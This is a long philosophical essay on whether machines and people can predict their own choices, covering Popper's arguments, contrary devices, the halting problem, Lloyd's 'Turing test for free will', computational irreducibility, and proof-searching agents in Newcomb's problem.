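Suppose the envelope program now adds a bonus of 50 pounds to whichever envelope its record of settled matters already names, and the cheques total 500 pounds on the left and 480 on the right. If the record has "left", the program compares 550 with 480 and prints "left". If it has "right", the program compares 500 with 530 and prints "right". Oddly, both entries are stable, since each leads the program to print the envelope it names. The cheque totals still affect the result, because a difference of more than 50 pounds would outweigh the bonus.

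If the program copies "left" from a log of earlier runs, the entry is correct, comes before the comparison, and doesn't result from it. That meets the definition of foreknowledge. But if someone had forged the log to show "right", the program would have entered "right", and that would also have been correct. The entry's accuracy doesn't depend on the log's accuracy, so the program doesn't seem to have found anything out. If the program printed whatever the record contained without adding anything up, making the entry would be its way of deciding.

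The original program doesn't have this problem. It adds no bonus, so it makes the same choice whatever entry it reads in the log. A forged entry would therefore be false, and a genuine one is correct without helping to cause the result.

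## Popper's argument that a machine cannot predict itself

The envelope program could copy its forecast from a log only because somebody had run it a thousand times and recorded the answers. Without a log, it would have to compute the forecast from information about itself. The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that no machine can do this completely. He made the case in a two-part 1950 paper, "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics", and again in *The Open Universe*, which he had largely finished by 1962 but did not publish until 1982. The book includes a section titled "The Impossibility of Self-Prediction".

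Popper cared about human freedom, but his immediate target was Laplace's idea that a great enough intelligence could calculate the world's future. He used the name "scientific determinism" for the doctrine that the future state of any closed physical system can be predicted. Quantum theory already gave people a reason to doubt this doctrine, but Popper thought it failed even in Newtonian physics.

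### Laplace's intelligence as a machine

Popper replaced Laplace's intelligence, which only observes the world, with a machine. As *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) explains, his predictors measure their surroundings, compute by physical means, and output their predictions on a display or tape. Their resources are finite, and so are their tasks, since no machine could be expected to print infinitely many decimal places. A typical task might be to predict where Jupiter will be at midnight on a given date, to within a thousand kilometres.

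Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, quotes a passage from Popper's *The Open Universe* about a predicting machine that knows all the universal laws of physics and can do every relevant calculation in mathematics and logic. The machine is also part of the physical system it has to predict. Popper asked whether this machine could answer every question about the future, including its own future.

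### Three arguments against self-prediction

One of Popper's arguments is named after Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who sets out to write his life story and finds after a year that he has only reached the day of his birth. He is adding to his life faster than he can describe it. Suppose a predictor has to describe its own state completely and writes the description on a tape. The tape is part of the machine, so a complete description has to cover what is on the tape. But each line the machine writes adds something new to the tape, which needs another line to describe it. If the argument is right, the machine can't give a complete description of itself that includes that description. The argument doesn't rule out more limited self-predictions, such as predicting the temperature of the machine's casing.

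Popper based another argument on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system (one that derives theorems from axioms by mechanical rules) containing enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable, and can't prove its own consistency. As Rummens and Cuypers reconstruct the argument, Popper asks a computer to predict whether it will later be able to settle whether the information it then holds is consistent. The computer can't settle the mathematical question of consistency, and Popper infers that it also can't settle the physical question of what it will be able to do.

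An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if there is even one statement a system can't prove, it must be consistent. If the machine could prove "I will never prove that I am consistent", it would in effect have proved its own consistency, which Gödel showed a consistent machine can't do. So a consistent machine of this kind never proves its own consistency, and it also can't prove that it never will.

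But the unpredictable fact is a very special one. Rummens and Cuypers reply that we could build a better predictor, which answers mathematical questions with an error message. It would then be easy to predict its response to a question about consistency. Popper's argument also concerns what the machine will never print, whereas Ada's decision has a deadline. Whether the machine will print a certain proof by noon depends on a finite number of steps. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking those steps, though the checking may take until after noon.

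Popper's remaining argument, which MacKay later applied to brains, is that reading a report about itself changes a machine, so the report goes out of date. The machine therefore can't predict its state after reading the report if the report accounts only for its state before.

The problem also arises when machines try to predict each other. Watkins, in *La unidad del pensamiento de Popper*, a Spanish translation of an essay he published in 1974, calls this the Oedipus argument, after the prophecy that led Oedipus's parents to abandon him and so helped to bring about what it foretold. A second machine can predict what the first can't predict about itself, but only if the first isn't trying to predict the second in return. The second machine's own future states then remain unpredicted, and if a third machine predicts those, its own states remain unpredicted. Watkins concludes that adding machines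 only shifts the unpredictability from one machine to another.

Popper thought the second machine could not keep its influence on the first negligible, as an astronomer's influence on Jupiter is. His reason, as Fink explains it, is that a predictor has to amplify the weak signals it gets from the things it observes. If it is observing another predictor, it will amplify that predictor's influence too, however slight. A machine that could successfully predict the others would have to stay outside what Popper called the "society of predictors".

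This is a good reason to think that no machine inside the world can predict everything in it. But it doesn't show that there is an event no machine can predict. Takács quotes Popper's statement in the 1950 paper that "for every physical event there exists a predictor" able to reproduce the event in another system. A series of machines, each monitoring the one before it without being monitored by it, might include a predictor for every event even though no machine in the series predicts them all.

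### Whether the regress ever has to start

Rummens and Cuypers find Popper's arguments interesting but very complex. They do not find them fully convincing, and they think Popper seems to admit as much. In their view, the Tristram Shandy and Oedipus arguments show only how much a finite machine can know about itself. They wanted a result that would also hold for a predictor with unlimited powers.

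Fink's more basic objection is that the Tristram Shandy argument assumes the machine keeps correcting a preliminary prediction, as in Oldenquist's regress, when it could look for a stable one from the start. In classical physics, a measurement may disturb the thing measured, but the disturbance obeys the same deterministic laws as everything else, so the machine could in principle calculate it.

Fink calls this a fallible intuition, and his caution is sensible because a stable prediction doesn't always exist. Still, his objection shows that the strength of a regress argument depends on the method that generates the regress.

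### What Popper concluded about determinism

Popper held that the universe itself is open, meaning that some future events are not yet fixed. Watkins separates two doctrines, which helps show how far Popper's arguments support this view. Metaphysical determinism is the view that the future is as fixed as the past. Popper compared it to a film whose coming frames are already on the reel. Scientific determinism adds that there is no limit in principle to how much science could find out about that future beforehand. Someone can consistently accept metaphysical determinism and reject scientific determinism, and Watkins thought most determinists of his day had retreated to that position.

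The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, reports that Popper thought the film picture irrefutable and wanted to show only that it doesn't follow from science. Maynard Smith agreed that it doesn't. He had given up Laplace's argument because he thought no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the necessary information. But he rejected Popper's later idea that thoughts and feelings might move the body independently of the brain events that embody them.

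The step to an open universe depends on a rule about the burden of proof. In Watkins's account, Popper held that a hypothesis that conflicts with deep common-sense convictions needs support, and that we may reject it once its best support is gone. Metaphysical determinism conflicts with the common-sense conviction that we can do something about the future but not about the past. Its main support was scientific determinism, which is false if no machine can predict itself. Watkins admits that a determinist may reject the rule, or may find determinism as obvious as anything in common sense.

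Even if we accept the rule, Popper is wrong about what supported determinism. People came to believe in it because astronomers could predict eclipses and the return of comets, using laws that seemed to leave nothing to chance. The astronomers hardly affected the objects they studied, so their successes are no less impressive if a calculating machine can't list the contents of its own memory. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) says that Popper "confuses determinism and prediction". That is a little unfair, since he was explicit about which doctrine he was attacking, but it does apply to his last step.

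Gödel drew a different lesson. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* quotes Rucker's notes of a conversation in which Gödel said that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a mischievous person who learned it could act so as to falsify it. He concluded that the theory exists, "but that no mischievous person will learn it". His confidence is surprising, but his position is consistent and keeps the determinism that Popper wanted to give up.

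### A program that contains its own text

Computers were new when Popper wrote, but computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can and can't do, already contained a result that bears directly on Tristram Shandy. The American logician Stephen Kleene had proved his recursion theorem in 1938. It implies that for any computable operation on the text of programs, some program performs that operation on its own complete text. For example, if we can write a program that counts the letters in another program, we can write one that counts the letters in itself.

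This sounds impossible for Tristram's reason. A program that contained a full copy of its own text would have to contain the copy inside the copy, and so on. The trick is to use one piece of text twice, as in this instruction:

> Print the following text, then print it again inside quotation marks: "Print the following text, then print it again inside quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will write out all of it, including the quotation, even though the quoted part contains no smaller copy of the instruction. The quoted part is a finished piece of text, and the reader follows the words outside the quotation marks by copying it once without the marks and once with them.

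A program can do the same. One part stores a coded description of a second part. The second part reads the description, uses it to work out the text of the first part, and joins the two texts together. The program then has its entire text in memory and can print, search or run it.

So a machine can, in one important sense, describe itself completely without an endless series of corrections, as Fink hoped. But the program obtains its *text*, which stays the same while it runs. Tristram was trying to keep up with his life, which corresponds to the changing content of a program's memory. Kleene's theorem doesn't refute the Tristram Shandy argument about a running record, but it does show that a machine can know how it works.

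### A program that waits for itself

With its own text and the two lists of cheques, the program seems to have everything it needs to predict its choice, because it could run the text and see the result. *Undecidability everywhere?* notes that a predictor could in principle predict a finite system by simulating it long enough and fast enough, and then raises the question of what happens if a finite predictor tries to predict itself.

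Suppose a programmer rewrites the envelope program so that it always obtains a forecast before it decides:

```
choose(left, right):
    forecast = run choose(left, right) to the end and take its answer
    record the forecast as settled
    add up left and add up right
    return the name of the envelope with the larger total
```

The program starts by running a copy of itself, which starts by running another copy, and so on. No copy ever reaches the line about adding. On an ideal computer this goes on forever, and on a real one it stops when the memory runs out. If the program didn't try to predict its own choice first, it would choose the left envelope within a fraction of a second.

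This program does not act against a forecast of its output. If somebody gave it the forecast "left", it would record the forecast, add up the cheques and return "left", so a stable prediction exists. But the program as written never returns anything. There are two consistent outcomes of the kind Fink suggests looking for. Either the copy and the program both return "left", or neither ever returns an answer. Running the program produces the second, so a machine that simulates itself may not arrive at a stable prediction even when one exists.

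Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, describes a single simulation that gets stuck in a similar way. A computer in a sealed room simulates every molecule in the room, including its own, to predict whether the last of a row of dominoes will fall. It must announce the result beforehand by moving a block with a mechanical arm. The simulation advances moment by moment until the arm is due to move. To continue, it needs the direction of the arm's movement, but that depends on whether the last domino will fall, which the computer hasn't calculated yet. In Syrakos's example, moving the block also makes the announcement false. But the simulation gets stuck before that matters, and it would get stuck at the same point if the arm only rang a bell.

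Syrakos considers letting the computer guess the result, continue on that assumption, and correct the guess if it turns out wrong. This method fails in his domino example because every correction is wrong too. It works for the envelope program, which can run a copy of itself that receives the guess "right" instead of making its own forecast. The copy adds up the cheques and returns "left". The program changes its guess to "left", runs another copy, and gets "left" again. It can then record a correct forecast before adding up the cheques itself.

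But this program probably does not know its decision before making it. The copy added up the same lists by the same rules, so by the time the forecast is ready, the program has completed a computation that fixes its answer, and the addition that follows only repeats it. Ada would be in much the same position if she predicted her decision by going over her own reasons. A defender of the claim about choosers can therefore treat a complete self-simulation as a decision made early. A counterexample would need a forecast produced some other way.

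### The whole state and the single fact

Syrakos argues that a computer can't predict every detail of its future state, even if nothing is set up to make the prediction fail. This is much harder than predicting one thing it will do. A weather computer can't represent every molecule of air, so it represents the atmosphere as a set of large volumes. A computer predicting itself can ignore its atoms, but it can't ignore its bits, because a single bit may decide which instruction comes next. It therefore needs one bit of memory now for each bit of its later memory, which leaves no room for anything else it has to do.

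Counting supports part of this. A memory of 1,000 bits can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different states. If the machine keeps 100 bits free for other work, the remaining 900 can distinguish only 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, so no 900-bit code can describe every state the machine might be in. Some states could still be described very briefly, such as the one in which every bit is zero.

Syrakos also argues that a machine which predicted itself at double speed would know its entire future. Its state after 5 seconds would represent its state after 10, which would itself represent its state after 20, and so on without end. He thinks a finite machine can do this only if it never changes. That is too strong, because a counter that starts at zero and adds one every second keeps changing and is still predictable in this way. Anyone who reads it at 5 seconds can double the number to find what it will show at 10, and double it again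 for 20. The counter doesn't need to store an infinite future, because a short rule generates it. Syrakos's argument does suggest that a machine can predict itself ahead of time in full detail only if its behaviour has a pattern that allows a short cut, and a machine doing complicated work often has no such pattern.

A choice between two envelopes is one bit of information, however many bits the chooser has. An enormous number of memory states lead to "left", and predicting the choice doesn't require predicting which of them will occur. Suppose the left envelope contains ten cheques, each for at least 80 pounds, and the right contains six, each for at most 100. The left total is then at least 800 pounds and the right total at most 600. A program that has its own code can work out that it returns the name of the envelope with the larger total. It can therefore record "left" before it adds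 up anything, without running a copy of itself. At that point it hasn't computed either total, or what its memory will contain halfway through the addition.

A defender may object that counting the cheques already compares the envelopes, so this program has also decided early. That may be so, though the program hasn't yet done the adding and comparing that its instructions call for. This dispute is about what counts as deciding, and Popper's arguments don't help settle it because the tape that has to describe itself and the report that goes out of date both concern descriptions of a whole machine. A single bit that stands for "left" doesn't have to describe how the machine stored it, and recording it doesn't change what this program returns.

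Popper sometimes worded his conclusion so that it seems to cover single choices too. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which says that no scientific predictor, human or mechanical, "can possibly predict, by scientific methods, its own future results". The envelope that a program will name is surely one of its results. But Popper was thinking of the growth of knowledge, where his conclusion is much easier to believe. A physicist who could predict every detail of next century's theory would already have the theory. Ada already understands both of her possible answers at ten o'clock, so a forecast that she will accept doesn't require any idea she doesn't yet have.

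Popper also had less to prove than the claim about choosers requires. He defined scientific determinism as a doctrine about every closed system and every future instant, so one question that a machine can't answer about itself is enough to refute it. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* makes a related criticism, that predictors of Popper's kind are better suited to the question of whether the physical world as a whole is predictable than to whether a particular process is. Ada's decision is a particular process, so showing that she can't be certain of it at ten requires showing that she can't predict whether she will take the job, not just that there is always something about herself she can't predict. The claim about choosers requires the same to be true of every chooser and every decision.

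## Devices that falsify predictions, and the time it takes to predict a program

Popper's arguments leave open whether a machine could always answer one particular yes-or-no question about what something will do. A simple device shows that it can't, at least if the machine has to give the device its answer. Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light that takes a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. Such contrary devices are easy to build. Syrakos prints a program of about a dozen lines that asks the user to predict whether it will choose "true" or "false", then chooses the opposite.

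Takács imagines a predictor that must say whether a box will light its blue or red bulb at noon. The predictor knows all the laws of nature, has unlimited computing power, and understands how the box works, including that its designer built it to make predictions fail. At one minute to noon, the predictor must press a blue or a red button to give its prediction. A small circuit detects which button was pressed and lights the other bulb, so the prediction is wrong despite the predictor's knowledge and computing power.

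The philosopher Michael Scriven started the modern debate in 1965 with his paper "An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior". Scriven's chooser has the same information as the predictor and can do the same calculations, so it works out the prediction without being told and does something else. MacKay's observer at breakfast could succeed by secretly writing down "prunes", but secrecy would not work with Scriven's chooser. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information must imply either a false prediction or none at all, so nobody could rationally predict the choice from it.

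### What a predictor can know but not announce

Rummens and Cuypers, in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, show that this conclusion goes too far. They ask a predictor to print a prediction P, which is 0 or 1, at time t1. At a later time t2 a chooser, such as a voter in a referendum, performs an action A, which is also 0 or 1. The prediction succeeds if

P = A.

But the voter sees the printout and is contrary, so

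A = not-P.

Together these equations require that P = not-P, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies that.

Something will still happen at t1 and t2, even though the equation has no solution. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find an answer. Then P is 0 and A is 1, and in a deterministic world the earlier state had already fixed both. An external observer, whose predictions have no effect on the world, could calculate from that state that A will be 1. So the information that Scriven's predictor has can imply the right answer. According to Rummens and Cuypers, Scriven confused what the information implies with what somebody inside the world can infer from it and print.

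They explain the difference by counting unknowns. The laws and the initial state already fix the values of P and A, so requiring P to equal A adds a further condition, and nothing guarantees that it holds. The external observer's prediction is a third quantity, which the observer can set equal to A.

The embedded predictor can follow this reasoning too. As Rummens and Cuypers point out, it can know that it will print 0 and that the voter will then choose 1, but it can't print "1" without making that prediction false. Similarly, a predictor in front of the bulbs could press the blue button while privately and correctly expecting the red bulb to light. So a contrary device prevents a correct *announcement*, but the claim about choosers is about what they can be certain of.

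### Why the predictor fails

According to Rummens and Cuypers, some of Scriven's early critics, including David Lewis and J. S. Richardson (1966), thought that the outcome depended on who could calculate faster. On this view, the predictor can make a second, secret prediction that accounts for the chooser's defiance. If the chooser discovers that prediction and defies it too, the predictor makes a third, and so on until time runs out and the faster calculator wins. Rummens and Cuypers reply that even an infinitely fast predictor would win only by waiting until the chooser had no time left to react, which hardly counts as prediction. We can prevent this by requiring the predictor to answer at 11:59.

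That reply works for the box with two bulbs, but speed does matter in Scriven's own version, because his chooser has to calculate the prediction before it can defy it. If the chooser hasn't finished calculating by noon, it can't defy the prediction.

Rummens and Cuypers attribute the failure to the physical effects of an embedded predictor's prediction. Ismael asks instead why anyone expected determinism to allow a perfect predictor. In Newtonian physics, no list of past events fixes what happens next, because something not on the list might interfere. We would have to add that nothing else exists, which no amount of observation from inside the world could establish. In relativity, the obstacle is that no influence travels faster than light. Light from a flash near Saturn at 9:45 would not reach Earth until about 11:00, so Ada's friend could not allow for the flash at 10:00, although it might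 affect what happens at noon.

This is a good reason to deny that anything inside a deterministic world could be Laplace's intelligence, but it doesn't explain why the predictor fails against the box. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* makes a similar criticism of the idea that predictors fail because they can't measure anything with perfect precision. Small errors need time to grow, and a contrary device might operate before they do. Its builder could also make it tolerate small errors, for example by having it respond the same way to any lever position within a certain range. Flashes near Saturn seem equally irrelevant to a box on a table. Somebody who has read every line of Syrakos's program knows everything relevant and still can't type in a correct prediction. Ismael agrees that the predictor may not be missing any information, and attributes its failure to the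 fact that the prediction is one of the causes of the event it predicts.

Dorst prefers to say that a predictor with a contrary device in its future can't know the laws of nature. This is possible if the laws are only a summary of everything that happens, including in the future. But this limit seems unnecessary to explain the box, since a predictor could know the laws, know that the voter will choose 1, and still print 0.

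### The halting problem

Victor Gijsbers traces the predictor's failure to a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. The halting problem is to write a program that can tell, for any program and any input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved that nobody can write one. Suppose somebody had, and call it H. We could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input:

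```
D(text):
    ask H whether the program with this text
        stops when it receives its own text as input
    if H answers "it stops", run for ever
    if H answers "it runs for ever", stop
```

When D is given its own text, it runs for ever if H answers that it stops, and stops if H answers that it runs for ever. H is wrong either way, so no program can do what H was supposed to do.

Dorst notes how closely the proof resembles the story of the contrary device.

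| Light box | Halting proof |
|---|---|
| The predictor | H |
| "Which light will flash?" | "Will D stop?" |
| The wire that brings the prediction to the box | The line in which D asks H |
| The wiring that flashes the other light | The lines in which D does the opposite |

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, in which each entry records whether the row's program stops when given the column's text. The diagonal entries show what each program does with its own text. D reverses all of them, so it differs from every program in the table in at least one place. But D is also a program, so it should have its own row, and it would have to differ from itself, which is impossible.

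According to Takács, Gijsbers infers that Rummens and Cuypers were wrong to treat either revealing the prediction or the predictor being inside the world as essential. If something in the world can carry out the predictor's method, it can work out the prediction for itself and do the opposite. An external observer using the same method would then be wrong too.

Gijsbers's argument works against an external observer only if the chooser can complete the observer's method of prediction before it has to act. Suppose the observer simulates the whole world, moment by moment, up to noon. A chooser that tried to defy the result by running the same simulation would have to simulate itself running it. Like the envelope program that waited for its own forecast, it would never get an answer, and the observer's simulation would correctly show it still calculating at noon.

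Syrakos thinks the halting problem is irrelevant because it concerns unlimited time. We can find out what state a program will be in after a trillion steps by running it for a trillion steps, but we may be unable to find out whether it will *ever* do a certain thing. He imagines an immortal, deterministic man who may or may not one day say the word "abibliophobia". If a simulation of the man's next thousand years doesn't contain the word, he might still say it the year after. Syrakos is right that Turing's theorem doesn't apply to Ada, who has to decide by noon, but a similar proof works for programs with a deadline.

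### Whether the box refutes determinism

Takács concludes that contrary devices refute scientific determinism, Popper's doctrine that science could in principle predict every event from within the world. This is correct if the predictor has to reveal its predictions. But Takács also recommends defining determinism as this doctrine, which makes the refutation sound more important than it is. The light box doesn't threaten determinism in the ordinary sense, because it follows strict causal laws. The predictor fails because the box follows those laws reliably.

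Takács also argues that no physical agent can predict its own decisions, even if nobody designed it to be contrary. Suppose Peter has a computer that stores the complete state of his brain, S, and the laws, L. It deduces that he will do P and displays this on a screen. Reading the screen changes Peter's brain. The premises are now L, S and the fact that he has learned the prediction, and these may imply that he will do something else, P′.

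The step to P′ is a mistake. If L and S imply that Peter will do P, then he will do P, because a valid deduction stays valid when a premise is added. L and S would already have to determine that he reads the screen. He can do P′ only if S left something out, such as the screen, and then the computer never had all the information that the argument assumes it had. Takács also mostly says only that learning a prediction *may* make it obsolete, which isn't enough to show that Peter can never predict himself.

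Syrakos wrote his paper to oppose attempts to use contrary devices to find hidden freedom in determinism. In the basic version of his domino puzzle, we predict whether the last domino will fall by putting a block in one of two slots. A block in the "it will fall" slot props the domino up, while a block in the "it will stand" slot leaves it unsupported. Without the word "predict", the task is to make the domino either fall while propped up or stay up unsupported when its neighbour hits it. The laws of physics rule out both. Similarly, nobody could correctly predict that a square on a sheet of paper will be empty if the only way to say "empty" were to fill in that square.

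This seems a decisive reply to anyone who thinks the box reveals a gap in the laws, since the task is impossible because the laws leave no gap. But Syrakos also holds that the whole puzzle comes from an arbitrary convention about what the slots mean, and that can't be true in every case. Swapping the labels on the slots would make correct predictions easy, but we can't do the same with Ada's belief that she will accept the job. Syrakos himself says that a person who defies a prediction responds to its meaning, whichever language it is in.

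### Choosers that defy their own forecasts

If the predictor is also the chooser, its belief takes the place of the button. The predictor in front of the bulbs could expect red while pressing blue, because the box responds only to the button. A chooser that responds to its own beliefs can't form a correct forecast without also responding to it. If Ada is contrary, she would do the opposite of whatever she was certain she would do, so she can't know her decision in advance. For such a chooser, the argument is as rigorous as Turing's proof, and it needs no assumptions about how brains store beliefs.

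But it covers only choosers with that disposition. Ehtibar Dzhafarov, who reviewed Syrakos's paper and disagrees with its main point, describes an omniscient Demon trying to predict whether he himself will move in exactly one hour. Whatever the Demon predicts, he knows he can do the opposite, and Dzhafarov says this leaves him in "predictive paralysis". But being able to do the opposite doesn't mean he will. If the building is on fire and he intends to survive, he can safely predict that he will move. Ismael likewise stresses that people can override any prediction about themselves until the last second. That may be true, but Ada's ability to override a forecast makes it false only if she uses it.

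Most people are probably neither contrary nor indifferent to predictions. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that we defy a prediction under certain conditions, such as when we learn that the predictor is trying to manipulate us. We might also defy it after learning that it rests on a social or biological cause of our preferences that we would rather not give in to. If neither is true, we may have no reason to object. If somebody predicts that you will help your neighbour repair a shed tomorrow, and you see no good reason not to, you will probably help, and the correct prediction won't make you less free. Unpredictability isn't enough for freedom, since the light box is unpredictable in the relevant way and nobody thinks it is free.

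### The same proof with a deadline

A single contrary program is enough to refute a predictor that is supposed to work for *all* programs, and this is true even if every program has to finish on time. Suppose someone offers us a program called `predict`. We give it the text of any program, an input for that program, and a time limit of T steps, where a step is one basic operation of the computer. If the program finishes within T steps, `predict` correctly tells us whether it will return "left" or "right". It also saves time, because it never takes more than nine tenths of T. We can use it to write this:

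```
contrary(text):
    forecast = predict(the program with this text,
                       its own text as input,
                       a limit of T steps)
    if forecast is "left", return "right"
    otherwise, return "left"
```

Suppose T is 1,000,000 and `contrary` is given its own text as input. The call to `predict` takes at most 900,000 steps, and copying the text into place and reversing the answer might take another 1,000. `contrary` then finishes within 901,000 steps, which is inside the limit, so `predict` should have predicted the output of `contrary` correctly. But `contrary` returns the opposite of whatever `predict` predicts, so `predict` can't exist.

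The figure of nine tenths is arbitrary. If a predictor saves any fixed share of T, we can choose a limit long enough that the time saved is greater than the time needed for copying and reversing. The proof rules out only a general predictor that is *clearly* faster than the programs it predicts. A slow one is possible, because we can always run the program and see what it returns.

The proof also doesn't apply to a predictor that sometimes answers "I don't know". If it gives that answer about `contrary`, then `contrary` returns "left", and the predictor has made no mistake. Lloyd mentions this possibility when discussing methods that fail some of the time.

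### What Lloyd concludes from it

Lloyd's argument in "A Turing Test for Free Will" relies on this theorem, which he takes from a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. He begins with the halting problem, which shows that no general method can tell whether a decider will ever reach a decision. Then he turns to his deciders with a time limit, and concludes that any general method of predicting them must sometimes take longer than the decider takes to decide. (His proof ignores the few steps it takes to reverse the answer, so strictly it leaves room for a predictor that is slightly faster.)

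Lloyd then considers deciders that can simulate themselves and other deciders. The same argument shows that such a decider can't always predict her decision within the time she would need to make it. As he puts it, "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." He thinks this explains why people feel free even if their decisions are determined.

The test in Lloyd's title consists of four questions that a decider asks itself: whether it makes decisions, whether it reasons in a way that a computer could simulate, whether it can model its own behaviour and that of others, and whether it can predict its own decisions. If it answers yes to the first three and no to the last, Lloyd expects it to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it can't model anything, but he thinks a phone's operating system might pass. He says that anyone who answers yes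 to all four is lying.

People can still predict some of their own decisions. Lloyd tells a story about a restaurant in Santa Fe where he used to study the menu for a long time and feel that anything was possible. He always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife always knew that he would. She had a quick and reliable method for predicting his order there. The theorem doesn't rule out such methods, even if Lloyd uses his wife's to predict himself.

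The theorem shows that for every predictor there is some program it can't predict quickly, but that program may be different for each predictor. A particular program with a particular input answers either "left" or "right", so one of two trivial programs, each of which just prints one of those words, gives the correct answer immediately. This doesn't help anyone find out *which* answer is correct, but it does show that the theorem alone can't establish that any single decision is unpredictable. He sometimes writes as if it could, moving from the result that no decider can know her decisions *in general* without a process as long as the decision to the claim that she can't know what her decision will be without effectively simulating all of it.

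Ismael criticises Lloyd for a different reason. A chooser could use the result of a simulation to do the opposite, so Ismael thinks that limits on computing have nothing to do with our inability to predict ourselves. Even a chooser who could solve the halting problem would be no better at predicting itself. This is right about choosers who would defy a forecast. But if Ada would accept the job whatever she believed about her decision, she has no tendency to falsify the forecast, and Ismael's explanation doesn't apply. Lloyd's explanation might apply if she couldn't predict her decision any faster than she could make it.

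### Processes without a short cut

To show that, we would need to know something about how Ada makes decisions, for example that the process has no short cut. We can often predict a complicated thing without following all its parts. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, give the example of a gas planet, whose orbit we can calculate without tracking its molecules. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such short cut, so that we can find out what it will do only by going through it in nearly full detail. He suspects that human decisions are like this, and that this is why our will appears to be free.

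Wolfram didn't prove his suspicion or define irreducibility exactly. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed a definition for processes that produce a numbered series of results. Roughly, such a process is irreducible if any efficient program that computes its hundredth result must, in effect, also compute the previous ninety-nine. Krumm and Müller point out that it isn't clear how many processes meet this definition, or whether it is the right one for studying free will. The timed theorem can't supply the missing proof, because it shows only that no short cut works for every program.

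How quickly the envelope program can be predicted may depend heavily on its input. If the cheques are of all sizes and the totals are close, adding them up may be the quickest way to compare them. In the earlier case of ten large cheques against six, counting them was enough. Ada's decisions may vary in the same way. Predicting whether she will take a much better job seems easier than predicting which of two similar jobs she will choose.

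Krumm and Müller think that the speed of a prediction has no bearing on freedom. They imagine John Smith, an emotional cook who on some mornings makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup in memory of his late Canadian wife. One evening, scientists scan John and his apartment, put the data into a powerful computer, and lock the computer in a safe. When they later open the safe, the computer has correctly predicted the omelette. Krumm and Müller argue that John's freedom depends on whether the simulation had to contain something corresponding to his thoughts about his wife, not on whether the computer finished before or after breakfast.

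They conjecture that any machine able to reproduce the output of every program must, for most programs, go through some version of the program's own steps, however long it takes. They call this computational sourcehood, because it would make the process itself the source of its results, even when another machine predicts them. They offer several ways to make the conjecture precise but don't settle whether it is true.

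A proof of the conjecture would support the claim about choosers more than Lloyd's theorem does. If every way of predicting Ada involved going through her reasons as she would, then any chooser who predicted itself would already have deliberated, and might be said to have decided. But the conjecture is about machines that can reproduce what *any* program does, and it allows exceptions. Lloyd's wife only had to predict what he would order for lunch, and she probably didn't go through his thoughts about the menu to do it.

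### Faster machines and messages

Even if a decision has no shortcut, somebody else may know its outcome first. Suppose the envelope program takes an hour because it has many cheques to add, and somebody runs it with the same lists on a computer ten times as fast. That computer takes just as many steps but finishes in six minutes. This is consistent with the timed theorem, which is about the number of steps, not minutes.

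The fast computer can then send the word "left" to the slow one. The slow program enters it in its record of settled matters and continues adding for another fifty-four minutes. The entry is correct, even though the program has not yet compared the totals itself. The theorem limits only what a program can work out for itself in a given number of steps, not what it can be told. The only remaining problem would be a contrary program, which would make either message false however fast the other computer was.

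Lloyd accepts that a computer might one day simulate a brain fast enough to reach the brain's decision before the brain does, and says it would be demoralising to receive the result. He also says that a decision remains indeterminate to the decider even if a neuroscientist predicts it before she knows it herself. That may be true if the neuroscientist doesn't tell her. If he does, and she isn't inclined to defy him, she has the information she lacked.

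Nobody knows whether such a copy of a human being is possible. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson treats it as an open scientific question whether quantum mechanics prevents anyone from scanning a living brain well enough to predict it. He also observes that one observer may be able to predict a system perfectly even if another cannot. Programs on ordinary computers, by contrast, are easy to copy.

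The defender can reply that the copy's decision *was* the program's decision. This reply can draw on Krumm and Müller, who propose identifying John with the pattern of thoughts and feelings in his brain, not with the matter in his apartment. If so, the safe contains another instance of John. He would then have decided on the omelette when the computer reached that point, and a scientist who told him so before breakfast would only be telling him about a decision he had already made.

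Oddly, this would mean that John's decision to have an omelette may have been made while he was asleep, in a safe he had never heard of. It would also be hard to say what he is doing an hour later when he stands in the kitchen, thinks of his wife and reaches for the eggs. The reply also works only for forecasts that come from a full copy of the chooser, not for those based on counting the cheques or on years of watching what someone orders for lunch.

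## Programs that search for proofs about their own actions

The envelope program can learn its answer early and go on adding because it never considers what would happen if it named the other envelope. Since about 2010, a small group of decision theorists has studied deterministic programs that do consider their alternatives. These programs know their own source code and choose by proving what would follow from each possible action. Learning its own action too soon can make such a program choose badly.

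### Choosing by proof

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes a program called `agent` inside a larger program called `world`. `agent` returns an action, and `world` runs `agent` and returns a payoff. `agent` can read the source code of both programs. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "if agent does A, world returns U", and then returns the action for which it found the largest U.

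Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the chooser will leave behind a second box containing 1,000 dollars. His predictor is another run of `agent`. `agent` can prove from the text of `world` alone that taking only the closed box pays a million dollars and that taking both pays 1,000, so it takes only the closed box.

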